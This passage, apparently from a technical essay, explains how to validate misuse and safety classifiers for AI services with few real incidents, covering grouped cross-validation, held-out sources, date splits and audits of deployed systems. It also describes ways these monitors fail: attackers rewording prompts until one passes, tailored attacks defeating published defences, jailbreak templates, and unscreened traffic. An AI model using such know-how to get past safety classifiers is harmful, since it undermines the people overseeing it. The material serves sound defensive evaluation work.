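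The test conversations were real, but GPT-4o both labelled them and wrote the training data. A probe that had learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes would therefore score well even where people disagree with that idea. McKenzie and colleagues labelled some of the conversations by hand and found high agreement with GPT-4o's labels, though they had already removed the ambiguous conversations.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran a similar test with attacks written by people. They trained probes and larger classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Their test set included 2,500 prompts from the earlier reward programme that had drawn a harmful answer from the model, as judged by the classifier that checked its answers. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier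 that used 2% as much compute as the main model, and retraining only the model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%.

The retrained-layer models had noticeably higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the final test. A team that chose between them by validation loss would have underrated the retrained-layer models. If the validation prompts came from the same synthetic source as the training data, as seems likely, validation loss mostly measured how closely each model had fitted that source. A few dozen real incidents may therefore be more useful for choosing between classifiers than for training one, though incidents used for choosing can't also be used in the final test.

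Small gaps between synthetic and real results also need careful reading. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) trained a classifier for sensitive documents on 78,358 examples, more than half of them from GPT-4. The classifier was right on 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents and 93.8% of 500 documents from public collections. This small gap may overstate how well the classifier transfers, because more than half of the 500 documents came from collections that had also supplied training documents. The 500 documents also covered only four of the seven categories, because there are no public test sets of leaked passwords, private financial records or classified files. For those three categories, the only accuracy figures come from synthetic documents.

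## Tests that hold out whole incidents and whole sources

Suppose the developer in the running example mixes the 40 incidents with their 800 variants, trains a classifier on a random 80% of the records and tests it on the rest. Each record has 20 siblings (the other versions of the same incident), and about 16 of them end up in the training set. The chance that a test record has no sibling in the training set is 0.2^20, or about 1 in 100 trillion. The test therefore measures how well the classifier recognises the 40 incidents it has already seen, and doesn't show the developer whether it will catch a new one.

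### How much a random split can inflate the score

The simple model from the section on small numbers of real positives, in which a probe scores texts along the line between two averages, gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests don't differ at all, so the true AUC is 0.5. With n incidents in the training set, the harmful average still contains 1/n of each incident's accidental features. The incident's siblings in the test set share those features, so they score higher than harmless records do. If texts vary in d independent directions, variants of one incident have a correlation of ρ, and both variants and harmless records are plentiful, a random split gives approximately

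AUC = Φ( √(dρ / 2n) ).

With 40 incidents and a ρ of 0.8, the AUC is 0.76 for 50 directions and almost exactly 1 for 4,096. Holding out whole incidents gives an AUC of 0.5 in both cases.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a leak between training and test data in a control experiment that should have been uninformative. Probes had to tell apart two language models fine-tuned on random data. Ordinary cross-validation gave AUCs close to 1 because the dataset contained identical activation vectors, and copies of some vectors fell on both sides of the split. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same fold removed the leak.

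Exact copies caused the same trouble in hate-speech detection. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two classifiers with nearly perfect published results on Twitter posts. The developers of one had tripled the hateful posts by copying them before splitting the data into training and test sets. With 15% of the records in the test set, about 98% of the hateful test posts had an exact copy in the training set. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied afterwards, the average F1 score fell from 94.5 to 79.6. The developers of the other classifier had learned its word features from the whole labelled dataset, including the test posts. Correcting that reduced its F1 from 93.1 to 73.1.

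Even the corrected scores were too high, because two users had written 65% of the hateful posts. When Arango and colleagues put each user's posts entirely in either the training set or the test set, F1 fell to 43.9 and 34.9, apparently because the classifiers had learned to recognise those two users. A safety team may therefore have to count ten incidents from one attacker as a single group.

### A procedure for 40 incidents

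The following version of cross-validation avoids these errors:

1. Give every incident a group number, and its variants the same number. Put incidents that share an attacker, a campaign or a jailbreak template in one group, then search for near-duplicates that still have different numbers.
2. Divide the groups into ten folds with about four incidents each. Divide the harmless records too, keeping each user's conversations together.
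3. In each round, set one fold aside and generate variants only from the roughly 36 incidents in the other nine.
4. Make every choice using those nine folds alone, including the layer, the penalty, the weight of the variants and the threshold. To set the threshold, hold out whole groups again within the nine folds.
5. Apply the finished classifier to the real incidents and harmless records in the fold set aside. Leave variants out of the test.
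6. After ten rounds, add up the results. Recall is the number of incidents caught, out of 40.
7. To get an interval, draw whole groups at random with replacement, recalculate recall, and repeat this a few thousand times.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the same advice for medical recordings and images, which often include many records from one patient. They recommend grouping each source record with everything derived from it before splitting. They add that repeating a bad split many times makes the result look stable but doesn't correct it.

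If each variant comes from exactly one incident, the developer can relax step 3 by generating all 800 variants once and dropping those based on held-out incidents in each round. But Tyagi and Heimersheim showed their generator all the real spam they had and asked for more, so each synthetic email could borrow from any real one. With that method, the developer has to run the generator again in every round. A similar problem arises when a person reads all 40 incidents and then writes the generator's instructions. The cleanest solution is for that person to read only some of the incidents and keep the rest for a final test.

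Step 5 leaves out the variants because including them would make the test look more precise than it is, and the score would partly reflect how well the classifier handles the generator's style. To check whether rewording defeats the classifier, a team can score variants of the held-out incidents separately.

If every group contains one incident, the interval in step 7 is close to the binomial intervals in the section on testing, and the binomial intervals are safer when the classifier misses few incidents or none. Resampling matters when groups are larger. Suppose one attacker is behind 10 of the 40 incidents, and the classifier misses 6 of those 10 and none of the other 30. Recall is 85%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the developer treats all 40 incidents as independent, but about 11 if the developer treats the attacker's 10 incidents as one group.

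To check the whole procedure, the developer can shuffle the labels and run it again, as Baygin and colleagues suggest. The AUC should fall to about 0.5. The developer has to shuffle the labels of whole groups, so that all versions of an incident still share a label. Otherwise, recognising an incident won't help the classifier, and the AUC will be about 0.5 even if the split is faulty.

Some mistakes in this procedure distort the results much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, deliberately introduced errors into cross-validation on 2,047 datasets. Including test records when rescaling features, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing among several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average. Copying test records into the training set inflated AUC the most, by more than 0.07 in extreme cases, and the effect was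 larger for flexible models than for logistic regression. Roth also found that the usual 95% interval, calculated from the spread of scores across folds, contained the true value only 55% of the time. All the datasets were tabular, so the figures may differ for text, but a team with little time should check grouping and model selection first.

A developer can also reduce the problem by giving rare cases more weight instead of copying them. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that using SMOTE before the split inflated accuracy on a dataset of telephone customers, but weighting the rare cases did not.

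### When one generator writes everything

Grouping by incident doesn't remove a style that all the variants share. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to name which of five chatbots wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, versus 20% for guessing. In further tests on several groups of models, accuracy stayed above 90% after another language model rephrased or translated the texts.

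In the running example, a language model wrote 95% of the harmful records and people wrote all the harmless ones, so a classifier could learn that machine-written text is harmful. It would then do very well on machine-written variants of incidents it had never seen, but badly on real attackers. Testing it only on real incidents would expose the problem. To prevent it, the developer can have the same model rewrite harmless records too, so that the model's style no longer predicts the label.

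Developers who have no real incidents to test on can at least train on text from three language models and test on text from a fourth, leaving out each model in turn. The models should come from different companies. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell apart four sizes of one model family only 59.8% of the time, so their text is evidently similar, and leaving out one size would be a weak test. A good result would show that the classifier doesn't depend on patterns specific to one model, but it could still depend on patterns that all language models share.

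Using the same generator for training and test text doesn't always inflate the score. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained a detector on GPT-written student feedback. The detector's F1 was 0.23 to 0.38 on text from four other models and 0.28 on new text from the original generator. But a detector that scores 0.28 has learned very little, so its score had little room to fall on text from other models.

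Public test sets can also end up in training data. To guard against this, *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps all records from public benchmarks out of its final test split.

### Three kinds of loss

A classifier that does well on its training data can disappoint in use for three reasons, and each requires a different test:

| What is new | Test that measures the loss | What limits its precision |
|---|---|---|
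| Incidents from the same population | Cross-validation or bootstrap by incident | Number of incidents |
| A source absent from the training data | Leave-one-source-out test | Number of distinct sources |
| Attackers who adapt to the classifier | Attacks by people who can query the finished classifier | Number of attackers, their skill and their time |

The procedure above corrects only the first of the three losses, optimism. Arango and colleagues' later experiments show the difference between the first and second losses. They limited how many posts any user could contribute and added hateful posts from another dataset. On users held out from this new collection, the two classifiers had F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8. On a third dataset, which neither had trained on, the scores were 51.6 and 54.1. Holding out users kept the classifiers from succeeding by recognising people, but both scores still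 fell by more than 20 points when the source changed.

The same experiments suggest that the variety of training posts matters more than their number. The new collection had half as many posts as the original dataset, yet training on it raised the two classifiers' F1 for hateful posts in the third dataset from about 21 to 53 and 62. Some of the gain may come from the second dataset's different topics and labelling rules, since Arango and colleagues changed those along with the mix of users.

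### Leaving out whole datasets

In a leave-one-source-out test, the developer trains on all data sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. Medical researchers call this internal-external cross-validation, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over setting aside a few hospitals or regions once. Efthimiou and colleagues give the example of developers who built models for HIV patients in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi and left out one country at a time. The developer still trains the final model on all the data. According to *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, random splits only estimate whether performance is reproducible.

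Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to probes that detect attacks on language models. Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions that attackers had hidden in emails or other material an AI agent reads. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin trained a logistic regression on a language model's internal states, leaving out each of the 17 resulting datasets in turn.

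| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. A conventional test set was no better than cross-validation. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets. Those test prompts were new to the probe, but it had trained on other prompts from the same six sources.

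The gap varied widely between datasets. For one collection of mixed attacks, accuracy was 97.9% on the official test set and 96.7% when the probe was trained without that source. For another, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The results also depended on the language model. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks hidden in tool responses, and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Even with an AUC of 0.912, recall was low at the false-positive rates a service could tolerate. When Fomin set the threshold to flag 0.4% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe caught 46% of the plain harmful requests, about 20% of the jailbreaks and 12% of the password attacks. That false-positive rate is still about ten times the rate at which half the flags were correct in the earlier self-harm example.

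Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for each. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. The pooled AUC is still useful because a service that uses one threshold for all its traffic has the same problem.

### What the probes had learned

Fomin's explanation is that a probe can exploit features that identify a dataset rather than an attack. If all the emails from one company's archive are harmless, anything typical of that archive becomes evidence that an email is harmless. Relying on such features works in cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing, but fails on a new source.

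Two findings support this. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time from sparse-autoencoder features, and 89.1% of the time from the raw internal states that the main probe used. Fomin also examined the 50 features with the largest coefficients, and counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset shrank its coefficient by at least half or reversed its sign. 28% of these features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cutoff of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give 14% to 56% for Llama.

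These findings show that shortcuts were available, but not that they caused the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they did. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, its AUC on left-out datasets hardly changed, probably because other features carried the same information.

None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
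|---|---|
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training the probe so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −0.5 and −1.0 |
| Giving each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Removing the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on a set of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on the attacks in tool responses. Removing 16 random directions made no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some information about harm. This would make sense if a dataset's typical phrasing is partly the phrasing of a particular attack. The developer in the running example has the same problem, because a clipped style shared by 30 of the 40 attackers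 may be a coincidence or a real sign of this kind of misuse.

One objection is that the benchmark made shortcuts unusually easy. Six of the 17 datasets were wholly malicious and five wholly harmless, so the source alone revealed the label for most of them. Fomin replies that the gap also appears in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On five of these, it averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out a sixth, which was 95% malicious and would have raised the average to 41.1. Recognising the source doesn't reveal the label in an evenly mixed dataset, so the probes must also have relied on clues to harm that hold in only one dataset. The reply is convincing on that point, though it rests on five datasets, one of which was 91% malicious.

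Safety teams often build training sets like Fomin's, with harmful records from one place and harmless records from another. In the running example, the incidents come from investigations and the harmless records from ordinary traffic, so a classifier could use differences in length, formatting or date as shortcuts. The developer can look for such shortcuts by removing the obviously harmful parts of each text and checking whether a classifier can still tell the two groups apart.

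### How many sources are enough

The Llama probe's recall on the six wholly malicious datasets, each left out in turn, was 99%, 91%, 79%, 71%, 56% and 43%. The average is 73% and the standard deviation s is 21 points. If these k = 6 datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the 95% interval for average recall on a new source would be

average ± t × s / √k,

where t is 2.57 for six sources. This gives 51% to 95%, even though the six datasets contain 23,120 prompts. Another 23,000 prompts from the same six datasets would hardly narrow it, but about 20 sources would bring the margin down to ten points. Recall on any single new source is harder still to predict, and could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

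The sources also have to differ from each other. Two of the six datasets contain only plain harmful requests. When Fomin left out both at once, average accuracy on this kind of request fell from 71% to 45%, so training on one had been helping the probe classify the other. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that leaving out hospitals in turn doesn't guarantee a model will work in settings the study didn't include, and advises looking at the differences between hospitals as well as the average.

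With 40 incidents, there may be too few sources for a useful test. In the example from the section on testing, 36 incidents came from an old filter and 4 from user reports. The developer can train on the 36 and test on the 4, but if the classifier catches 2 of them, the interval for its recall on user-reported incidents is 7% to 93%. The test can still serve as a warning. If the classifier catches nearly all the filter's incidents and none of the user-reported ones, it probably depends on whatever the filter was built to detect.

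Harmless traffic is easier to test this way because a developer can collect it from many products, countries and languages. The false positive rate can vary widely between sources. With the default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe flagged 0.4% of a held-out set of ordinary instructions but 17.4% of a held-out email archive.

A classifier may score poorly on a new source because it failed to transfer, or because the source is hard for any classifier of that type. Checkervarty distinguished between these explanations by also training the same kind of probe on the test source, with cross-validation. These probes reached an AUC of 0.98 for each of three concepts, so the lower scores of probes trained on synthetic data reflected gaps in the synthetic data. This check requires a fair number of labelled records from the new source, so a developer usually has to run it on a related harm with more incidents.

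### Splitting by date

Later attacks also count as a new source, and developers can test for them by training a classifier on older incidents and testing it on newer ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions kept recall at 99.7%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

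These figures probably understate how quickly a detector becomes outdated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so each template appears about 39 times on average, often both before and after the training cutoff. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day, weighted by their popularity on a website, and attached a different harmful request to each. They also tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were missing from the dataset, and it caught only 9% and 12% of them.

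A date split should therefore also keep each group together. The developer should date each template or campaign by its first appearance and test only on those that first appeared after the cutoff. With 40 incidents, the developer could train on the first 20 and test on the next 5, then train on the first 25 and test on the next 5, and so on. This gives 20 test incidents in all, each scored by a classifier trained only on earlier incidents.

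### Attackers who adapt

All these tests use incidents that already exist, but an attacker can send a new prompt, see whether the service blocks it, and try again. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of rewordings of a request. An attacker who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting one past it, if the attempts are independent and the service doesn't ban the account first. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance.

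Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to their detector, and Fomin says that leaving out datasets doesn't measure resistance to attackers who do. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve published defences by tailoring their attacks to them. Some evaluations mix the accuracy lost to such attacks with the accuracy lost on a new source. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the most accurate of ten released classifiers fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, but the new prompts were both unfamiliar and deliberately harder.

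To measure how much worse a classifier performs once attackers adapt to it, a developer has to let people attack the finished version, as Anthropic did with its reward programmes. More past incidents can't replace this test, because the attackers in those incidents were trying to get past an earlier system or none at all. The developer also has to repeat the test after any major change to the classifier.

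## Reports from classifiers in use

Several companies have published results from classifiers that run on live traffic. An operator can check everything its classifier flags, so these reports are a good source on false alarms. They can also give base rates and describe failures found in other ways. They are a poor source on recall, because few operators search the unflagged traffic for harm.

### OpenAI's moderation system

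In 2022 OpenAI built a small classifier to sort text into eight categories of undesired content. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

For some categories there was hardly any public data, so the team began with examples written by GPT-3. The instructions to GPT-3 combined random details, such as who was telling the story, when it happened and a word that had to appear. In each later round, the team scored a large random sample of real traffic with the current classifier, chose some prompts for people to label, and retrained the classifier. It chose some prompts at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

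Markov and colleagues compared this form of active learning with purely random selection. Both methods started from 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 samples of real traffic in each of three rounds.

| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
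| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 11.8 |

If these shares cover all three rounds, 6,000 labels yielded about 40 hateful threats with active learning, as many incidents as the running example has, and 2 without it. The ratio of 22 is very imprecise because it depends on the 2 prompts found without active learning. Its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 170.

Like Google's search for informative ads, this method rarely finds harm that the classifier doesn't already detect. Only the randomly chosen prompts can reveal such harm.

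The team then measured what each type of training data contributed. The table shows average precision on real traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| The same plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| All of these plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

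The synthetic examples made the classifier better at detecting hate, did little for self-harm and made it worse at detecting graphic violence. Many came from templates that paired an insult with either a group of people or an object, to teach the classifier that neither the insult nor the name of the group is hateful by itself. Such templates have little to do with self-harm or violence, so the results for those two categories are weak evidence about synthetic data written specifically for them.

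Real traffic improved performance on all three categories, especially self-harm. If active learning chose most of the 60,000 samples, about 1,000 of them would have concerned self-harm, 25 times as many incidents as the developer in the running example has.

The quality of synthetic examples mattered more than their number. When Markov and colleagues added twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and took each label from the instructions given to the generator, the classifier got worse. For rare categories, they had people label the synthetic examples, and these helped. They suspect that noisy examples do more damage when a team already has a large, clean dataset, so a developer with 40 incidents might benefit more from noisy synthetic examples.

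The team also used 100,000 unlabelled samples of real traffic to train some classifiers to represent that traffic and public examples similarly. With only public labels, this raised average precision on self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281, much more than the synthetic examples did. Once the 60,000 labelled samples were available, it added only 0.011. Fomin's similar method barely helped on datasets the probe had never seen, but OpenAI could use unlabelled text from the same traffic that the classifier would screen.

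OpenAI still runs small classifiers of this kind, but in some areas they now only select material for Safety Reasoner, the model that reads a written policy. Changing a rule for Safety Reasoner means editing the policy, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI says safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all compute in some recent launches.

On the public test set from the 2022 project, OpenAI reports an F1 score of 82.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 80.4 for the general model it was built from, which had no fine-tuning for moderation. The test set contains no real traffic, because OpenAI could not release any, and it has been public long enough that newer models may have trained on it.

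### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from expert knowledge rather than real incidents. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the agency to generate a synthetic test set.

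Anthropic also reported that the classifier, which detected 94.8% of harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful.

FedScoop put the total at more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 81 were harmless, and the classifier could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6% despite making no errors on them. This limit is inferred from rounded figures. Rounding alone would allow a harmful share of 71% to 75%, which would put the limit between 3.4% and 3.9%. A larger test set would lower the limit.

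Anthropic took the result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty-one prompts are weak evidence for that. The recall figure is more certain, with an interval of about 91% to 97%, but it applies only to synthetic prompts like those in the test. It may also be somewhat too high, because Anthropic refined the classifier more than once after the agency commented on its results, and the announcement does not say whether the final figures come from new prompts.

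Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, which produced the false alarms about Middle East news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified those conversations as harmless discussions of current events. A team can therefore tolerate more false alarms from a classifier if something with more context reviews its flags.

The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, since the testers could not have written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were employees imitating attackers, so their prompts are still synthetic records. Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, so its recall cannot be estimated.

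### An audit of 975 flagged documents

A classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags, as an audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper used a classifier called SafeLM to grade text for training language models from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). SafeLM gave 1.0% of documents the top grade. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 975 of these, confirming 2.7% (about 26 documents) as severe and rating 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code.

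SafeLM wrongly gave the top grade to just under 1% of all documents. Low precision is expected because severe documents are so rare, as in the self-harm example in the first section. Some of the disagreement may also arise because Claude applies a stricter definition of "severe".

Low precision did little damage in this project because Minder and colleagues were adding short moral reflections to harmful documents, and a false alarm only meant adding a reflection to a harmless document. They therefore treated every document graded 3 or higher as harmful.

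They also had Claude check 1,000 documents that SafeLM had graded 3 or 4, and it rated only three of them as severe. But grades 3 and 4 together are 3.7 times as common as grade 5. About 0.011% of all documents are severe and graded 3 or 4, compared with about 0.027% that are severe and graded 5. A team that acted only on grade 5 would miss about 29% of the severe documents in the top three grades. Because that estimate depends on three documents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 54%.

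Nobody checked the documents graded 0 to 2, which make up 95.3% of the total, and Minder and colleagues point out that their audit does not measure misses there. If 1 in 2,500 of those documents is severe, they contain as many severe documents as the top three grades combined. To rule this out, someone would have to check about 7,500 of them without finding a severe one.

### The Christchurch video

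On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The company's systems did not detect the video. Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice president, gave the company's explanation in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, writing that training such a system takes "many thousands of examples" and that events like this one are "thankfully rare".

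The other difficulty Rosen described was that harmless footage can look like a real shooting. If the system flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, reviewers could overlook the one real shooting among them. Facebook also could not rely on its users to report the video in time. The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended.

Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes a leaked internal review. The live broadcast of the attack had scored fairly low on Facebook's classifier for graphic violence, and the company's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of a broadcast. Facebook had few live-streamed shootings to train on, so it collected substitutes, including footage from police body cameras, recreational shooting, simulations and the military. Afterwards, its systems could flag a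 live-streamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

That is a big improvement, but the article does not say how many videos Facebook tested or how many harmless ones its new system flagged. Gizmodo also reports that Facebook's systems later missed at least two more live-streamed shootings and a bomb threat that ran for hours, so the substitutes did not solve the whole problem. The new system's failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many broadcasts it caught.

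Copies of the Christchurch video were a separate problem. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more afterwards. The blocked uploads made up 80% of the copies it found, but an unknown share of all copies. Some people had edited the video to get past Facebook's matching software, and others had filmed a television or recorded their screen. Rosen counted more than 800 visually distinct variants, some of which Facebook caught by matching the soundtrack.

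This resembles the running example, except that there was only one incident and people made the variants. The 800 variants are useful for recognising the same video again, and they show real alterations that a developer could imitate. They add very little for recognising the next attack, because they all show the same shooting from the same camera.

Rosen's figure of "many thousands" of examples applied to the systems of 2019. A pretrained model that already represents violence well might now need far fewer, as probes did for detecting spam.

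### Training on real attacks

Few operators have published what happens when they remove real attacks from their training data. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, reports a similar test using prompts from Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays security researchers for new ways of attacking language models. A classifier trained on 68,935 prompts, including 3,426 from 0DIN, missed 12.1% of attacks in a public test set. When the 0DIN prompts were left out of training, it missed 77.5%.

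These prompts are technically synthetic records too, because the researchers wrote them for a reward. But the researchers had developed their attacks against released products, and the result suggests that a few thousand such prompts can add something that 15,000 attacks from a public collection lack.

The size of the effect may be specific to this test. Its 338 attacks use only three methods, two of which attach a string of machine-optimised gibberish to a plain harmful request. The programme's submissions included such attacks, but the public training data may have contained few. Silverstein and colleagues also kept the threshold at 0.5, so some of the additional misses could come from lower scores overall rather than worse ranking. The classifier's false-positive rate on 100 harmless prompts was 9% (confidence interval 4% to 16%).

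Larger operators have plenty of real cases of at least some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned from them to strengthen its safeguards. It chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. If another developer built a test set from such published cases, it would contain only misuse that Anthropic had detected and thought worth describing, so recall measured on it could be too high or too low.

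### Looking for the misses

The easiest way to look for incidents a classifier misses is to compare it with another classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

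These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any attack that both systems miss. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, but this does not show how many real incidents those methods missed.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, had clinicians read a random sample of conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Ash has a separate classifier for signs of suicide risk and self-harm, trained on real usage data.

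The team drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings in which the judge had to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
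| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |

(The team raised the judge's threshold in December because the clinicians could not keep up with its false alarms.)

The classifier had therefore missed 80 genuine cases. Stamatis and colleagues do not give its recall, but the December figures allow a rough estimate. If all 156 conversations it detected were genuine, it caught 156 of 191 genuine cases, or 82%. The clinicians confirmed 51% of the conversations it had not detected. If the same share of the detected ones were genuine, it caught about 80 of 115, or 70%. Its recall was probably between these values, or lower if the judge also missed cases.

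One of the misses would have been hard to anticipate with synthetic data. A user had invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot decoded them and offered crisis resources.

To check the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing either system's output. They found six genuine cases, all of which the judge had flagged. With only six cases, the confidence interval for the judge's recall is 54% to 100%. At this 1% base rate, finding 100 test incidents by random reading would take about 10,000 conversations. At OpenAI's 0.04% rate for self-harm prompts, it would take 250,000.

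A filter's removal rate does not give the base rate. Google's advertising filter removes about 1 in 10,000 offers, according to Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, but it receives only offers that earlier filters let through.

The Ash study also shows how much a failure rate depends on its denominator. The chatbot still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 genuine cases that the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues divide the three remaining failures by all 800 conversations the judge had flagged, many of which were false alarms, and get 0.38%. Dividing by the 80 missed cases gives 3.8%.

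In the random sample, the chatbot offered resources in all six genuine cases. The researchers conclude from this that the whole system fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That is correct, but only about 1% of conversations contain a genuine case. The failure rate in genuine cases is what matters for a user at risk, and after six successes out of six it could still be as high as 39%.

None of these methods would find harm in traffic that the classifier never screened. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to seek help with a weapon, so the number of missed incidents may be small or zero. But coverage limits recall in any system.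 If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations it screens but 10% of all harmful conversations bypass it, it catches 85.5% overall.
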